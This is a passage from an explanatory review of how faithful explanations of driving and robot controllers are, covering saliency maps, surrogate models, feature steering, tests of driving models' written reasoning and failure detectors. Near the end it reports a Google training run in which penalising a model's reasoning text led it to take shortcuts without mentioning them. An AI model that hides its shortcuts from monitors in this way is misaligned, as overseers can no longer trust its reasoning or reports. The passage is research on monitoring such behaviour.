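In a car, a method that fails this way would behave much like an edge detector. Pedestrians and lorries have strong edges, so the display would outline them whether or not the controller had detected them. The explanation would be plausible but not at all faithful to the controller, and it would look most convincing on clear, high-contrast scenes like those in a sales demonstration.

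*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports a finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the results also depend on the data, so the test should not be the only basis for ranking methods. The results depend on the measure of similarity too. In the original experiments, scrambling the top layers changed the signs in the gradient map, so a correlation that counts signs fell to zero almost immediately, while one that ignores them did not.

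Passing the scrambling test is a minimum requirement. Gradient maps passed it, so they depend on the network, but in Amidar they were only weakly related to how well the network played.

### Simpler copies of a controller

A surrogate model is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that engineers fit to a controller's behaviour. They record *N* states that the controller *f* meets, along with its action in each, and choose the tree *g* that disagrees least often:

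disagreement = (number of recorded states where *g*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*)) / *N*

People then read the tree as an explanation of the network. Kohler and colleagues' small programs replaced the networks they imitated, but a surrogate leaves the original network in control. Rudin's objection that the user can't tell where the copy is wrong therefore applies to surrogates.

For handover, the place where it is wrong matters more than how often. Suppose engineers record 100,000 states at 10 a second, which is about 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 100 states, belong to a handover. That is 10 seconds of trouble. Compare two copies:

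| | Matches in 99,900 ordinary states | Matches in 100 handover states | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 99,900 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Copy B | 99,400 | 100 | 99.5% |

Copy A is wrong in every state where the driver needs an explanation, but it has the higher overall agreement, so an engineer who chose by that score would pick it. More ordinary driving makes this problem worse, because the handover states then make up a smaller share of the total.

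Scoring handover states separately would address this, but it takes a lot of driving. The 100 states in one handover are nearly identical frames of a single event, so they count as closer to one observation than to 100. By a standard rule of thumb, a copy that matches the controller in all of *n* independent handovers could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*. Getting that down to 1 per cent takes 300 handovers, or roughly 830 hours of recording at this rate. A fleet can collect that much, but a new software version changes *f*, and the count has to start again.

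A simplified copy that matches a controller's every action may still base those actions on different inputs. For example, de Haan and colleagues describe a driving network that brakes in response to a dashboard light. A decision tree fitted to that network could match its braking but use a rule about pedestrians instead.

A comparable robot experiment used a copy of a network's internal state instead of its actions. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5, a vision-language-action model for robots, and replaced the original values in the running model with the autoencoders' reconstructions. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance. But when the autoencoder worked on an average over the 50 positions in a planned movement, the robot's success rate in simulated tasks fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.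 Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing, which made up a small share of the variance but were necessary for the arm to work. An older model, OpenVLA, which picks each movement from a set of discrete steps, failed every task when the researchers inserted reconstructions at any layer but the last, because a small error was enough to select the wrong step.

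### Changing the internal state

Saliency maps and surrogates largely treat the controller as a black box. Since 2025, several groups have changed internal values in robot and driving networks and observed how the action changed. These interventions address the weakness of probes, which can find information that the network never uses.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, exploited the fact that certain layers compute a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

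layer output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

Only the weights *a*ᵢ change with the input *x*; the vectors *w*ᵢ stay the same. Because the robot model was developed from a language model, researchers can compare each *w*ᵢ with the language model's vocabulary, and some are close to words such as "slow" or "up". Häon and colleagues set the weights of selected groups of these vectors to a constant value and ran the model. In simulation, the arm moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

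On a real robot arm, with 10 runs for each setting, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions, and the researchers compared them with the actions the altered model would have sent. So there is evidence that the "low" and "slow" features cause behaviour, but little for "high" and "fast". Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a vector's meaning can change from one task to another, and that a group chosen for the word "slow" may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Those two states call for opposite responses from a supervisor, and a status display built on that group couldn't distinguish them.

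Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded a robot model's internal values during one task and wrote them into the same model while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 then reproduced the movements of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, compared with 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA, a smaller model, and 57.0 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, when someone had moved the target block 10 to 15 cm, the gripper went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed whether or not there was anything to grip.

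Grant and colleagues conclude that the internal state holds a movement tied to fixed coordinates and no concept of the object. The injection alone is weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. In the main experiment, they overwrote two late layers of the movement-generating module at every time step, which left little computation through which the camera image could have corrected the arm. Better evidence comes from a benchmark they cite, in which the robots' internal states were not altered. Moving objects slightly cut the success rate to zero for two well-known models and to at most 38 per cent for π0.5.

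If they are right, labelling features becomes much harder. In training, the soup tin always stood in roughly the same place, so a feature that responds to the tin also responds to the place, and steering that feature can't separate the two. This is the same problem as the Breakout tunnel, but inside the network. A display might read "reaching for soup" when the accurate label would be "reaching for the spot where soup usually stands", and the difference becomes visible only when somebody moves the tin.

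Gagvani and colleagues tested how individual features in a driving network affect its planned path. Turning a single feature up or down shifted the path smoothly, changing its sideways position, curvature or braking. The tests used recorded scenes, so no car responded to the changed plans. They also measured what determines the features' values by running 9,000 images through the network with three different route instructions and two different histories of the car's motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5 per cent. The remaining two thirds came from the route instruction and the motion history. That split partly reflects which instructions and histories the researchers chose to combine, but it makes the earlier 98.3 per cent match with the intended route less surprising, since the network receives that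 route as an input.

*Driving the Wrong Way* sets one internal feature at a time to its average value and measures how far each of the planner's predicted scores moves, such as those for avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights. This applies the logic of a perturbation map to features instead of pixels. Suppressing features associated with errors improved the planner's results on collisions, staying on the road and traffic lights. An engineer can suppress such a feature without retraining the network, even if the feature's name is slightly inaccurate.

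### From full explanations to monitors

The large AI laboratories have been moving in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December 2026, says that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how those interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer language models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Another is that the team needs to investigate why models have misbehaved. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced much the same change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

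According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one translation method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an internal state into a passage of text, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately.

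Nobody has correct answers against which to score a controller's sentences about itself, and this method partly avoids that problem by using the internal state as the answer. It is probably the most promising idea here for a machine that reports its own state. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful text, and they used other methods to confirm what the text suggested. The π0.5 result is another reason for caution, since a reconstruction that captures 95 per cent of the variance can still leave out what matters. The method has so far been applied to language models, and a driving network has no vocabulary of its own to start from. Anthropic uses tools of this general kind in its monitors, which Lindsey says are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

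Some researchers think full understanding is closer than this suggests. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most individual neurons in modern image and language models have one main function, and that researchers misread the early evidence to the contrary. A preliminary audit of one language model put the share at roughly 90 per cent. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the reactions and judges the work solid but partly overstated. If the finding holds for the vision networks in cars, engineers will find those networks easier to understand, but they would still need an intervention to learn which of many readable neurons made the car brake on a given occasion.

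### What the time budget does to the defence

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, which an engineer then tests by other means. This is a good defence of the maps, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only an afternoon of the engineer's time. The Amidar map gave the researchers the idea of altering the score, and doing so revealed that the network depended on it. Surrogates and steerable features can be useful in the same way.

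Defending saliency maps as hypotheses depends on testing them afterwards, and a driver has no time to do that. Even computing a map can take too long. Blurring one patch every 5 pixels across an image of 128 by 256 pixels takes about 1,350 runs of the network. At 10 milliseconds each, one after another, that comes to 13.5 seconds, nearly twice the 7-second budget in the BMW experiment. Parallel hardware could shorten this, and a gradient map needs only a single backward pass. Testing the map is the larger problem. Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples of play to measure the effect of each change to the score. The driver gets one approach to one crashed vehicle and cannot repeat it with the vehicle moved, so any conclusion drawn from the map is untested. At 120 km/h, the car also travels 67 metres while the driver looks at the map for 2 seconds.

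The supervisor of a halted warehouse robot is better placed to run an intervention test. If the saliency map highlights a strip of reflective tape on the floor, the supervisor can take about a minute to cover the tape, restart the robot and see whether it moves on.

Drivers can still benefit if engineers do the testing beforehand. Suppose a saliency map suggests that a network brakes for the shadows of bridges, and tests with edited images and on a closed track confirm it. Until someone fixes the fault, the car could look up bridges on its road map and announce "Bridge ahead. May brake." well before reaching them. The announcement takes 1.6 seconds at 2.5 words a second.

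## Intervention tests of explanations in words

Engineers have to write an announcement such as "Bridge ahead. May brake." in advance. A vision-language-action model composes a new sentence for each situation, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". Language-model researchers use the term "chain of thought" for text that a model writes while working toward an answer. A driver can read the model's sentence without training and will naturally take it as the car's reason for slowing.

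Words are easier to test than the rest of a network's internal state because anyone can edit them. A researcher can change the sentence, leave the camera images alone and see whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the sentence was not a cause of the path. The sentence could still be accurate if the same computation produced both it and the path, so researchers also change the scene and check whether the sentence and the path change together.

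### How the text reaches the steering

Write *x* for everything the model receives: camera images, the car's recent motion and often a route instruction. The model writes text *c* and then plans a path *a*, a list of positions for the next few seconds. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe this as drawing from two probability distributions:

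*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

Because *x* also appears in the second distribution, the network can compute the path from the images and motion alone. This arrangement allows the text to influence the path but does not require it to.

Designs differ in how they get from *c* to *a*. AutoVLA's vocabulary includes small movements as well as words. It produces both in one sequence, with the words first, and picks each movement based on everything before it. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model with a separate action module. The language model writes a sentence, and the action module uses the language model's output to generate an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, which software then converts into positions. The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds.

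The text is less directly connected to the car's path in ORION, where the planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the words. OmniDrive's planning component doesn't receive the text at all, so editing the text could not change where the car goes, but a passenger reading it would have no way of knowing that.

### Who writes the training rationales

A model learns to write such sentences from examples. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write these examples. For each of about 50,000 recorded moments, they gave GPT-4.1 the images, a structured description of the scene and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain the logic behind that path. People reviewed about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back 2.

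*Alpamayo-R1* finds three faults in earlier collections of this kind. Some rationales only advise caution, some mention facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather, and some cite events that had not happened yet, because the annotator could see the whole video. A model trained on rationales with the last fault learns a form of causal confusion. To prevent this, Nvidia marks the moment of decision and allows only evidence from before it. The annotator, a person or another model, then chooses at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list and names only the factors that led to them.

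These rationales are tidier, but they are still a third party's guesses at why another driver acted as they did, and such guesses can often be wrong. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label which objects in a scene were affecting the car. Human reviewers then corrected 46 per cent of 3,189 scenes, most often by relabelling a supposed cause as irrelevant. The tasks differ, but the gap between 46 per cent and 2 in 5,000 probably has a lot to do with what the reviewers were checking. It is easier to approve an explanation that sounds logical than a claim that the car would have behaved differently if a particular object had not been there.

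### Removing the text

Song and colleagues trained several versions of one driving model, each with something left out, and scored them in simulation on the next 3 seconds of driving:

| Version | Images | Written reasoning | Motion and route | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | yes | yes | yes | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | yes | no | yes | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | no | no | yes | 92.54 |
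| No motion or route | yes | yes | no | 79.19 |

This led to the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which is that current training produces a planner that relies on the car's own motion and route, while the written reasoning is a by-product that doesn't cause the plan.

The table alone is weak support for this. A version with no images did as well as the complete one, but that doesn't mean cars don't need cameras. Continuing the current motion is usually good enough over 3 seconds, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from the text even if there was one.

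Song and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. When they replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, the score on recorded drives fell from 92.56 to 92.39. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, the planned manoeuvre switched sides. In every output they inspected, the text still correctly justified the original turn while the path went the other way. Adding a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's real speed moved the end of the path by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed itself would have carried the car.

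They also measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next output. In the final layer, 27 per cent of the attention used to produce the path went to the motion and route, 19 per cent to the written reasoning and under 2 per cent to the images. Without the test that swapped the decisions, readers might have mistaken the 19 per cent for evidence that the written reasoning affected the path.

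Manalu and colleagues object that this work compares differently trained models and never edits the text of a fixed model. Swapping the decision is such an edit, but Song and colleagues report its effect only as a driving score, which may hide a change in the path, since two quite different paths can both score 92.

### Changing what the text means

Manalu and colleagues measured how a model's written text affects its plan. They let four published models write their text, then made each plan again from an edited version with everything else unchanged. One edit deleted the text, and another replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision stated in the text by having a language model rewrite it (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negating it with a template, or substituting the decision from another scene.

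Earlier tests on language models often had a simpler outcome, because an answer to a quiz question either changes or stays the same. A path consists of continuous numbers and will shift slightly after almost any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore had a language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

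*D* is the average distance between matching points on two planned paths. If the edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

Some models also change their paths more readily than others. To put them on one scale, the researchers blanked out each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. For Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, that distance was 3.28 metres. The table below gives each model's results as a percentage of its own distance. ORION's results come from a different set of scenes.

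| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision rewritten | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

The presence of text affects AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than its meaning does. Deleting AutoVLA's text moved its path considerably, but negating the decision in the text had almost no effect. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly changed its path, while wrong text moved the path by 0.48 to 0.64 metres. Perhaps the text normally repeats what the action module already gets from the images, and affects the path only when it disagrees with them.

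It is hard to say whether 14 to 19 per cent is a small effect, because blanking the cameras doesn't show how far a changed decision should move the car's path. A nudge within a lane might move a car half a metre, in which case 0.6 metres would be a full response. A change from stopping to continuing should move the path much further. A car at 10 metres a second that brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 25 metres, while one that keeps its speed covers 64 metres in the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead, so their paths end 39 metres apart. The edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2 metres on average, but that average mixes both kinds of decision, so it can't show whether the model responded fully to the nudges and not at all to the stops.

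*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, recommends judging such tests by the kind of decision, for example whether the car yields, instead of by the exact position of each point. It also recommends edits that leave the model in a believable state, which is difficult here because editing the text doesn't change the camera images. If the edited text puts a lorry on the left and the cameras show it on the right, a safe controller should go by the cameras. A weak response to false text could therefore mean either that words never matter or that good visual evidence outweighs a false sentence. In both cases, when the words and the cameras disagree, the words are a poor guide for the driver to what the car will do.

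Changing the scene avoids this conflict. Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason in the text, along with its shadows and reflections, from the video and reran the model from the start. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA. The new text never implied that the missing object was still there, so the text does depend on the images and passed this test as a report on the situation outside the car.

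The planned path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right around a stopped truck to a nudge left away from a vehicle entering the lane, while the planned path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which the text specified left or right, they checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121.

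A flaw in the measurement may explain Alpamayo's poor figures. Alpamayo plans positions in a frame centered on the car, with one axis pointing the way the car faces at the moment of planning. Its training labels include a steering decision called the "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift to one side that never crosses a lane line. The Alpamayo examples that Manalu and colleagues print with a direction are nudges.

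Consider a car travelling at 15 metres a second round a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. In 6.4 seconds it covers 96 metres, and the bend alone carries it to the left by about

96² / (2 × 500) = 9.2 metres.

If the car moves half a metre to the right on a left-hand bend to pass a parked van and holds that position, its path still ends 8.7 metres to the left. The test would count this as a contradiction, although the car did what the text announced. On a straight road, the car has often returned to the middle of the lane before the path ends, so a few centimetres of drift determine which side it finishes on.

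If most of the 155 statements were nudges, the test would therefore find agreement about half the time whatever the car did. Coin tosses would give 77.5 agreements on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so 71 agreements is well within the range expected by chance. The typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only 0.01 metres apart. These results are equally consistent with a model whose words are unrelated to its steering and a model that nudges as announced. Measuring the car's distance from the centre of the lane as it passes the obstacle would distinguish the two.

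The bend does not affect the editing experiment, because each edited path is compared with the same model's original path on the same road. However, the experiment measured how far the path moved but not in which direction, so it can't show whether "nudge right" moved the car to the right.

AutoVLA's endpoints were about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns and lane changes, and an endpoint can reflect those. Its text gives the correct direction in 93 per cent of cases, even though changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. An accurate "turning left" is useful to a driver whatever produced it. "Turning left because the right lane is blocked" also gives a reason for the turn, and an accurate direction isn't evidence for that reason.

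### Questions about causes, and a conflict over Alpamayo

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify causes at all. It distinguishes objects that are affecting the car now (a green light), objects that could soon affect it (a pedestrian waiting at the kerb) and objects that are merely visible (a parked car on the far side). Its 7,285 questions include whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

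Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model not specially trained to drive, scored highest of the 13 models, with 70.6 per cent of its answers correct. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5, which Nvidia built from a model of the same family, scored 36.9 per cent.

A score below chance usually has a cause other than lack of knowledge, such as a tendency to answer "no" or trouble with the format. Chembu and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, and they attribute ORION's score of zero on multiple-choice questions to this. Alpamayo's labels also train it to write a sentence about its next manoeuvre, which gives it little practice at answering test questions.

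Across the 13 models, the question scores had almost no correlation with errors in the planned path (*r* = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. So a model that explains traffic well doesn't necessarily drive well, or vice versa. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether a model's words influence the path it plans.

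Chembu and colleagues tested two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, in a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the models' reasoning with each of five incompatible rationales: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, speed up, turn left, and turn right. With the cameras on, each model's path barely changed from one rationale to another. OpenREAD's paths began to diverge when the researchers masked the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even when they masked both the cameras and the motion history, and they conclude that its action module never uses the rationale.

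Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect of meaning in the same model. Several differences might explain this:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 events | 1 scene |
| Data | Nvidia's, in the model's native format | nuScenes, a different collection |
| Edit | the decision in the model's own sentence | five rationales written for the test |
| Measure | metres moved, minus the paraphrase effect, over three runs | visual comparison of plotted paths |

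The number of scenes may be a sufficient explanation. An average shift of 0.6 metres could come from a minority of ambiguous scenes in which the words decide between plans, and an open junction with a green light is not ambiguous. Small shifts are also hard to see on a plot. *CausalDriveBench* scores its forward plans over 3 seconds. If a shift grows with the square of time, as it does under a constant difference in acceleration, a shift of 2 metres at 6.4 seconds is only about 0.4 metres at 3 seconds.

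The result with everything masked needs another explanation. Without images or motion history, the model had almost no other input than the rationale, yet the rationale still made no difference. Either the action module can't use the text, which Manalu and colleagues' results contradict, or the inserted text never reached it. Manalu and colleagues checked for the second problem by feeding each model's own text back through the same route.

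Another result in *CausalDriveBench* also suggests that the reasoning text has some influence. When a written prompt asked for a path in an altered scene, such as one with a red light, Alpamayo-1.5 returned essentially its original path in only 34 per cent of cases, compared with 98.7 per cent for ORION. However, the alteration was described in the prompt, not in the model's reasoning, and some of the changes in path may be due to a different time window. The reasoning text probably has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5, but too little to notice in easy scenes.

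### Tying the words to the action, or doing without them

Rewarding agreement between the text and the path during training can strengthen the link between them. Nvidia's training includes such a reward, and *Alpamayo-R1* credits it with a 37 per cent improvement in consistency. According to Manalu and colleagues, the published Alpamayo-R1 model did not go through this reinforcement stage, but Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture, did. Negating the decision moved the path by 3 per cent of the blanking response in Alpamayo-R1 and 18 per cent in Alpamayo-1.5, so the extra training probably gave the words more influence.

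Chembu and colleagues suspect that the agreement reward caused Alpamayo's poor question score, because it discourages any reasoning that doesn't fit ordinary driving. OpenREAD, whose training grades its answers separately from its path, lost only 2.3 percentage points compared with the general model it came from, while Alpamayo lost 33.7. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on three models, none of which they retrained.

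*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, shortens the text instead. The model picks 2 to 6 labels from a fixed vocabulary, such as "decelerate", "prepare right turn" or "yield to hazard", and the component that plans the path can use them directly. To make the training labels, software identifies the manoeuvre from the recorded path, and several vision-language models generate possible reasons for it. The reason with the most agreement across models becomes part of the label.

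Short labels take less time to generate than ordinary reasoning. On a data-centre chip, 80 words or word fragments of ordinary reasoning took about 280 to 307 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 9 or 10 metres. Six labels took 39 to 66 milliseconds, within the 83 available to a car that replans 12 times a second. In lane changes, the labels also reduced the average sideways error at the end of the path from 1.62 metres without reasoning to 0.65, compared with 0.77 for a version that wrote full sentences. However, when the team first trained labels and control together, the error in forward position over the first 2 seconds rose from 0.28 to 1.17 metres, so they had to give each task a separate part of the network.

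The design gives up detail. "Yield to hazard" doesn't specify which hazard, and the model can't report a situation for which the vocabulary has no label. It is also unclear how much the labels control the car's path. *XCoT-VLA* measures accuracy, speed and training stability but doesn't edit the labels to see whether the path changes, and labels can improve a network during training without controlling it afterwards. An easy test would be to replace "change left" with "keep lane" and see where the car goes. If the path changes to match the edited labels, they would suit handover better than free text, since a driver can take in two or three of them at a glance.

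*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) presents LCDrive, a model that reasons without words. LCDrive proposes one second of driving, predicts in numerical form where the surrounding vehicles will be, then proposes the next second, and continues until it has covered five seconds of driving. It does this twice, then chooses its actual path with both imagined futures available.

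LCDrive's average error over 6.4 seconds was 1.63 metres, compared with 1.65 for a model that reasoned in text and 1.76 for one that did not reason. In Tan and colleagues' table, the text model did better than LCDrive in 9 of 15 types of scenario, including cut-ins and lane changes, although they write that LCDrive did better in every type. The text model had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of reasoning is better.

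Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reasoning is hard to turn back into something a person could read, for instance on a display in the car. This applies mainly to the predicted surroundings. The proposed movements use the same vocabulary as the final path, so a display could draw them on a map. A driver could then see the proposed paths, but not the predictions of what other vehicles would do.

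Tang and colleagues see this trade-off across the field. The representations that people can read most easily tend to be the least closely connected to the action. They suggest that future systems may need both a compact internal representation for control and a faithful external account for people. The external account would be another report about a separate process, so engineers would have to test it in the same way.

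### Training on the report

Grading a model's explanations during training can lead it to leave things out, even when the aim is to improve them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to stop a language model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The fall did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, though anyone monitoring the run by reading the text would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

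The model in that run was not driving, but the mechanism does not depend on the task. Grading the text changes the text, but it changes the behaviour only if the two are firmly connected. The experiments on driving models suggest that this connection is often weak. Penalising the text "braking because of a shadow" might stop the car braking for shadows, or it might only teach the model to write "braking for a pedestrian" instead.

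Nvidia also grades the text directly, using a large reasoning model to score the quality of Alpamayo's rationales. Training against that score raised it by 45 per cent. The grader can check whether a rationale fits the scene and makes sense, but it can't observe what produced the path, so the rationales may only have become more plausible. Editing rationales before and after this training, and comparing how much the edits change the path, would show whether the rationales had also become more faithful, provided the edits weren't used in the training.

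## Tests of whether a controller can tell that it is about to fail

A warning of failure, unlike a reason for an action, can be checked by letting the machine continue and seeing whether it fails. Roboticists have tested many failure detectors this way, mostly on robot arms, where a failure is usually no worse than a dropped block. The better detectors catch most failures in the laboratory, but few of the tests show that the alarm comes before the failure has begun.

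### Noise and ignorance

A controller's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Some events are unpredictable however much data engineers collect, such as which way the car ahead will turn at an unmarked junction. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, arises when the training data contained too few similar situations, and training on more of them would reduce it. A controller can allow for noise by leaving a bigger gap, but ignorance is a reason for a person to take over, because the controller's output could be wrong in any direction.

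A single percentage can't separate the two. Suppose engineers train two networks on the same data from different random starting points, and each estimates the probability that the car ahead will turn left:

| | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Junction under snow | 95% | 5% | 50% |

Entropy, measured in bits, expresses how evenly a probability is spread over the possible outcomes. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both rows, and it splits into two parts:

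entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + disagreement between them

At the ordinary junction, all the uncertainty is noise (1 for noise, 0 for ignorance). Under snow, most of it is ignorance (0.29 for noise, 0.71 for ignorance), although each network on its own looks sure of its answer.

### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar input

A network that classifies a lane as clear or blocked typically computes a score *z* and converts it into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "clear" and "blocked", not on how close it is to any training example. Suppose *z* = 2*x*, where *x* is some feature of the image that ranged from −2 to 2 in training. At *x* = 2 the network gives "clear" a probability of 98.2 per cent. If low sun on a wet road pushes *x* to 10, the probability rises to 99.9999998 per cent,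 even though the image is unlike any in the training set. Many large networks consist of straight-line pieces joined together, so their scores also tend to keep growing far from the data. Training doesn't correct this, because the training set has no examples in that region to show when the network is wrong.

Unfamiliar input can also produce a familiar internal state in the network. A network that discards distant stationary objects, like the one in the stalled-car example, would be as confident with an overturned lorry ahead as on an empty road, and a detector that read only the network's internal state would miss the lorry too.

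Engineers can reduce overconfidence by calibrating the controller, which means adjusting its stated probabilities until, for example, 90 per cent of the predictions marked "90 per cent" come true. The match holds only on average, and only for data like those used for the adjustment. Calibration also doesn't make the probability useful as a warning. A car that fails on one trip in 1,000 and always displays a "99.9 per cent" chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but it displays the same figure on the trip when it fails.

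### Disagreement among several networks

The snow example suggests a detector. Train *M* networks on the same task, let each propose an action *a*ₘ, and measure how far the proposals lie from their average *ā*:

*D* = (1/*M*) Σₘ ‖*a*ₘ − *ā*‖²

The detector raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold λ.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a variant that tracks changes in the disagreement among three networks. The tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt on real hardware. The variant raised an alarm in 32 per cent of 320 failed runs and 2.5 per cent of 80 successful ones.

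Their own method uses a world model, a network trained on successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show a few steps after a given series of commands. The score is high when the model gives the real image a low probability. At the same false-alarm rate, the method caught 95.6 per cent of the failures with a camera on the robot's wrist, but only 46.2 per cent with a fixed camera.

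The signals differed most in which failures they caught. These are the counts for three kinds of failure in the needle task, with the wrist camera for the two image-based signals:

| Failure | Networks disagree | Image is unfamiliar | Scene changes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure grasp | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Blood on the lens | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slips | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

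Disagreement among the three networks did not reveal any of the cases of blood on the lens, although it ought to expose this kind of gap in what they had learned. All three were trained on the same demonstrations, so the blood probably caused the same error in each.

### Conformal thresholds

Engineers seldom have enough recorded failures to set λ by trial, so most of these methods set it from successful runs, using a technique called conformal prediction. Huang and colleagues recorded *N* successful runs, took the highest score in each, and sorted these peaks from lowest to highest. For an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at position

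⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *N* = 19 and α = 0.05 this is position 19, the highest peak of all. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that its peak beats the other 19 is 1 in 20.

The argument holds for any network and any score, but it assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that nothing systematic sets it apart from them. If engineers calibrate a car in summer, the guarantee doesn't cover driving in snow. The 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets they might have recorded. With only 19 runs, about one set in seven gives a threshold whose long-run false-alarm rate is above 10 per cent. And α can't be smaller than 1/(*N* + 1), so guaranteeing at most one false alarm per 1,000 trips on average takes at least 999 successful calibration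 trips.

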